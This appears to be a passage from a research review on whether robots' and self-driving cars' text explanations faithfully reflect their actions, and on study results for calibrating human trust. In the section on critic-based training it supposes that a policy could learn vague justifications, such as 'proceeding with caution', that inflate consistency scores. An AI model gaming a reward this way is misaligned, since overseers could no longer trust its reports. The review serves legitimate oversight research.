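Here R is the reasoning, T is the path, X is the scene, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. The condition requires that reading the reasoning does not help to predict the path for someone who already knows the scene.

Irrelevant text would meet this condition. If a car wrote "I am driving carefully" in every situation, its text would not help anyone predict what it does, so the mutual information would be zero. A car that explained its actions faithfully could fail. Suppose a parked van blocks the road and there is room on both sides. The car writes "pass on the left" half the time and "pass on the right" the other half, and always does what it has written. The text completely determines which way the car goes, but the car fails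 the condition because the mutual information is one bit, the maximum for a choice between two equally likely options.

In runs with a fidelity score of at least 50%, the planned path was off by 1.69 metres on average, compared with 2.28 metres in the other runs. A low score could still serve as a warning of poor driving. Low scores and larger errors may occur together only because busy scenes are harder to drive through and contain more objects for the text to leave out. Computing the score also requires a reliable list of the objects around the car, which a passenger does not have.

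### Evidence from inside the policy

Researchers can also look for causes in the network's internal activity, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the text the policy generates. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) compared vectors inside a VLA's layers with the vectors that represent words in its vocabulary, which was possible because a VLA starts out as a language model. They grouped the vectors with similar meanings, and some groups corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction. When they activated these groups while the robot was running, its behaviour changed.

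A vector may lie close to the word "fast" because of what the network learned from web text, and have nothing to do with how the robot moves. The last step, activating the vector, matters most because it tests whether the name fits. Ahmed and colleagues' experiment with named features is convincing for the same reason.

Features for speed and direction describe what the robot is doing, but an explanation should give the reason. To check the claim that a robot braked for a pedestrian, researchers would need a feature that responds to pedestrians and affects braking. This work is at an early stage. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that several influential papers on robot learning included no analysis of their policies' internal representations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) reports that no earlier study had systematically examined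 how a VLA's internal computation responds to different changes in its instructions.

Internal evidence can mislead people too. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* tests, on five VLAs, the common shortcut of averaging a network's activity over all input positions before analysing it. The researchers could reconstruct the averaged activity accurately, but averaging had destroyed information the robot needed to act. The analysis would have looked successful if they had checked only the reconstruction. *The Answer Is Not the State* notes that conclusions from activation patching, another common method, which copies internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes, depend on how researchers alter the input and which measure they choose.

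Still, a well-tested feature could show why pedestrians are missing from the explanations in Mayumu and colleagues' study. Suppose researchers have already found a feature that responds to pedestrians and makes the car slow down, and the car passes a pedestrian without mentioning her in its explanation. If the feature was inactive, the car probably failed to detect her, and the developer needs to improve its vision. If the feature was active, and switching it off makes the car plan a faster path, then she influenced the driving and the developer needs to fix the explanation. No published study of a robot or car appears to have made this comparison.

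## Can explanations be changed so that trust becomes better calibrated?

Developers can try to improve a robot's explanations, its policy or the way people judge those explanations. Improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others. For example, a self-driving car's written explanations might match its driving more often without helping passengers notice when the driving is about to go wrong.

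### Training the text and the driving to agree

Mayumu and colleagues measured mismatches between Alpamayo-R1's text and its movements, and one possible remedy is to train a policy until the two agree. Developers already train driving models to plan better paths, and they might hope that this improves the explanations too. Foutter and colleagues checked this on 200 driving samples, using versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator compared the two versions' explanations for each scene and judged whether each one fitted the camera image. Sideways errors in the planned path shrank most reliably when the explanation had also improved. But the path often improved when neither explanation fitted the scene, and sometimes when the earlier explanation was better.

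They then rewarded agreement directly, using a second model, called a critic, to score the first one's output. The critic estimates whether two parts of a driving record agree, such as the stated manoeuvre and the planned path. They trained it on 40,000 records. A quarter contained explanations that Google's Gemini had written for recorded drives, and a quarter came from the driving policy itself. The researchers corrupted the other half by swapping parts or having a language model insert contradictions. Gemini then labelled the pairs of parts in each record as consistent or inconsistent. When four people labelled 100 of the records, Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of them, depending on which parts were compared.

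During reinforcement learning, the policy received this reward, along with a term for keeping to the required format:

reward = −(path error) + Σ ln c(u, v)

Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one. c(u, v) is the critic's estimate of the probability that two parts agree, and the sum covers the five pairs in Foutter and colleagues' consistency test. If every pair has an estimated probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one of them drops to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.72, so a single clear contradiction lowers the sum much more than slight doubt about all five pairs.

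The researchers trained the policy on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| Reward used in training | Path error | All five pairs agree | Description fits image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Path error only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Judge's comparison with reference reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
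| Path error and critic | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Compared with training on path error alone, the critic raised overall consistency by 18 points but also raised path error by about 4%. It beat the judge-based method by only 3.9 points, and the judge-based method was better at making descriptions fit the image. Even with the critic, nearly three in ten paths did not fit the justification.

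These scores may overstate the improvement because Gemini both supplied the critic's training labels and judged the results. If Gemini rates vague justifications such as "proceeding with caution" too highly, the critic will learn to do the same, the policy will learn to produce them, and the final score will rise. The comparison with human labels doesn't rule this out, because it used records from before the policy was trained against the critic.

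Higher consistency also doesn't show that the text gained any influence over the driving. Training on path error alone raised consistency from 27.7% to 43.4%, although the reward didn't depend on the text's description of the scene. A policy that drives more sensibly will match sensible text more often, whether or not it uses the text.

Foutter and colleagues hoped that consistent reasoning would help most in rare situations, so they used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 German scenes and to grade the responses. The critic-trained policy's text and path both responded properly in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (about 4.5%) for Alpamayo and for each of two other versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The critic-trained policy's path responded properly in 21 scenes, so in 16 of them the text didn't properly account for the car's reaction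 to the hazard.

The experiments did not measure passengers' trust. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, explanations that didn't match the road or the manoeuvre made people less confident, so removing mismatches would probably make them more confident. The path errors on ordinary German roads would not justify that extra confidence, because the critic-trained policy planned slightly worse paths than the policy trained on path error alone, even though its text was more consistent.

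### Checking movements against the plan

Instead of retraining a policy, developers can check its movements before the robot makes them. *Do What You Say* describes a method for a simulated robot arm that writes a plan for each step of a task, such as picking up a can of soup. The method works as follows:

1. The policy proposes ten different sequences of movements for the current step.
2. A simulator works out the result of each sequence.
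3. A vision-language model compares images from before and after each sequence with the written step, and decides whether the sequence achieved it.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The researchers tested the method on a policy trained on their largest set of demonstrations, making 50 attempts at each task:

| Tasks | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
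| Familiar | 89% | 97% |
| Familiar, with reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |
| New camera position and background | 25% | 45% |

The check improves the policy's behaviour without changing its text. It helped because the plans were usually better than the movements. For example, when the policy had trained on the smallest set of demonstrations, its plans for familiar tasks were always correct, and most failures came from carrying them out badly. But the check can only choose among the movements the policy proposes. With that training set, it did not help with new combinations, where success was 18% without it and 16% with it.

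The simulator also gave the robot an advantage that a real one would not have. The researchers tried each sequence in an exact copy of the simulated world, then continued from the copy in which a sequence had passed. In effect, the robot could make up to ten attempts at each step and keep one that worked. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of the ten would succeed 97% of the time:

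1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ = 0.97

The actual gains were smaller, probably because sequences proposed for the same scene tend to fail for the same reason, and because the vision-language model sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was holding an object. A real robot can't undo a mistake such as dropping a cup, so it would have to predict the result of each sequence before acting, and a wrong prediction could lead it to carry out a bad sequence.

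Even a perfect check would show only that the movements achieve the stated step. If the plan were to put a hot pan on a plastic tray, movements that put it there would pass. So would movements that hit someone's hand along the way, if the final images looked right. *Pre-VLA* (2026) instead scores proposed movements for safety and expected value before the robot makes them, which raised average success in simulation from 30.8% to 37.6%. Such a check could reject a dangerous movement even if it fitted the plan, but it would not make the robot's explanations more accurate.

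If a robot checks its movements against its plan, that could still justify trusting it to do what it announces. People using the robot guide dog reported more trust when it did what it had announced. But this check doesn't give people better grounds to expect that the announced action will be wise, or that any reason the robot gives is the real one.

### Asking for help at the right time

A robot can also state its confidence, as the reconnaissance robot did, but this helps only if the stated confidence is lower when the robot is wrong. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, compared two ways for an image classifier to estimate its confidence. Both versions labelled 80% of images correctly. One used the probability that the classifier assigned to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other used a second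 network, trained to output 1 when the label was right and 0 when it was wrong.

Participants worked through 50 images with each version. For each image, the classifier either asked for help or declined it, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over. They then saw the classifier's label and confidence, and rated their trust in it so far. Eight people took part in a first round. Their trust was about 34% higher in the version with the second network (p = 0.0002), and they made fewer mistakes of both kinds:

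| Average per session | Label's own probability | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that people let through (of about 10) | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Correct labels that people replaced needlessly (of about 40) | 9.37 | 4.10 |
| Images the team labelled correctly | 90% | 95% |

People relied on the classifier more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which improved the resolution of their reliance. If they had only become more trusting, they would have taken over less often and let more wrong labels through.

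It is less clear whether their trust ratings became better calibrated. A 34% rise would bring a rating of 60 out of 100 to about 80, which matches the classifier's accuracy, but it would bring a rating of 70 to about 94, which exceeds it. As with the reconnaissance robot, participants may also have been rating the classifier's usefulness as a partner, and the version that asked for help at better times was more useful.

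The improvement may also have little to do with people's own judgement. Someone who obeyed every request for help would have made fewer mistakes with the second network, because its requests were better timed. If the network became unreliable, that person would make more mistakes. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially in new situations, where a robot's supervisor most needs a warning.

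In a second round, with eight more people and a different rule for when to ask for help, trust rose 52% and reliance improved similarly. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at the company that ran the study, and had experience with AI. They labelled clear photographs of single objects, such as ships and dogs, so they could easily correct the classifier. The study did not use a physical robot. A person asked to take over from a car or a robot arm may have less time and may not know what to do.

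### Making people think before they agree

People may ignore even a good warning, so some researchers have tried cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs. In one, people made their own decision first and could change it after seeing the AI's advice. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw advice only if they clicked a button.

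The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, but failed to recognise the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The results below are for choosing the ingredient to replace, with the three forcing designs combined:

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
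|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think significantly reduced how often they followed wrong advice (p = 0.003), but it did not significantly improve their overall results, possibly because it also led them to reject some good advice. The AI was right about three quarters of the meals, and a rough calculation from the table puts people's accuracy on those meals at about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

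The experiment also doesn't show that deciding first is the best of the three designs, because the differences between them were not significant. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among these people, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, and the smaller increase was not significant.

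Later tests have had mixed results. In two studies, of 264 and 210 people, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI advice caused in psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that making people look at the faces before seeing the AI's advice brought no significant overall improvement. People who asked for the advice were more likely to follow it, right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

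An experiment on written plans is closer to the task of supervising a robot that reasons in text. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some of the plans and drafts contained deliberate errors. Some people first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, and others considered what would happen if a step changed. People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes (corrected p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions.

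Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions work best, but one of their analyses casts doubt on this. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, they found that people had lower odds of judging the work correctly with those questions than with no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). People found the questions about changes more helpful, although those questions did less to stop them from accepting errors.

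Attempts to correct overreliance can increase it. In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) note that some appear to do so by implying that the AI is better suited to the task than it is. A robot that asks its user to approve every plan might give the same impression, especially if the user soon starts approving plans without reading them.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

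People may accept bad advice because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In a simplified form, and assuming that a check always reveals a mistake, checking is worthwhile when:

chance of a mistake × cost of accepting it > effort of checking

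Five studies tested the idea with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where finding the exit alone was hard, but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. When the AI gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people did no better than with the answer alone, because they still had to trace the route themselves. A higher reward for correct answers also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts.

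In an exploratory study, the researchers made mistakes as obvious as they could by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but the group was very small and the display practically pointed out each mistake. A robot could use such a display only if it could detect its own mistakes, and then it would do better to correct them.

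Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, apply a similar argument to earlier research. They listed 29 experimental tasks in which people made decisions with explained advice from an AI. They judged that the explanation let people check the answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which may have influenced their choices.

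They conclude that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether people can use it to check the answer. For example, a correct route through a maze is useful no matter how the AI found it. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do and help developers find faults. A supervisor who has to predict what a car will do at the next crossing needs that longer-term knowledge.

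Checking also becomes harder to justify as robots improve. If a robot's error rate falls from one in five to one in 1,000, the expected benefit of each check falls by a factor of 200. People will sensibly check less often unless checking becomes much easier or mistakes much more harmful. They may then miss the rare failure, even if they know exactly how reliable the robot is.

People can check some robot explanations almost at a glance. The traces in Zawalski and colleagues' experiment included the positions of objects, so a screen could show a labelled box around each one. When their robot mistook a hammer for a screwdriver, a person could have seen the word "screwdriver" on the hammer and stopped the arm. A paragraph of fluent reasoning would have taken longer to read and might have hidden the mistake. The box would be a useful warning only if the arm usually reached for the object in it.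 A developer can test this by moving the box in the trace and watching where the arm goes.
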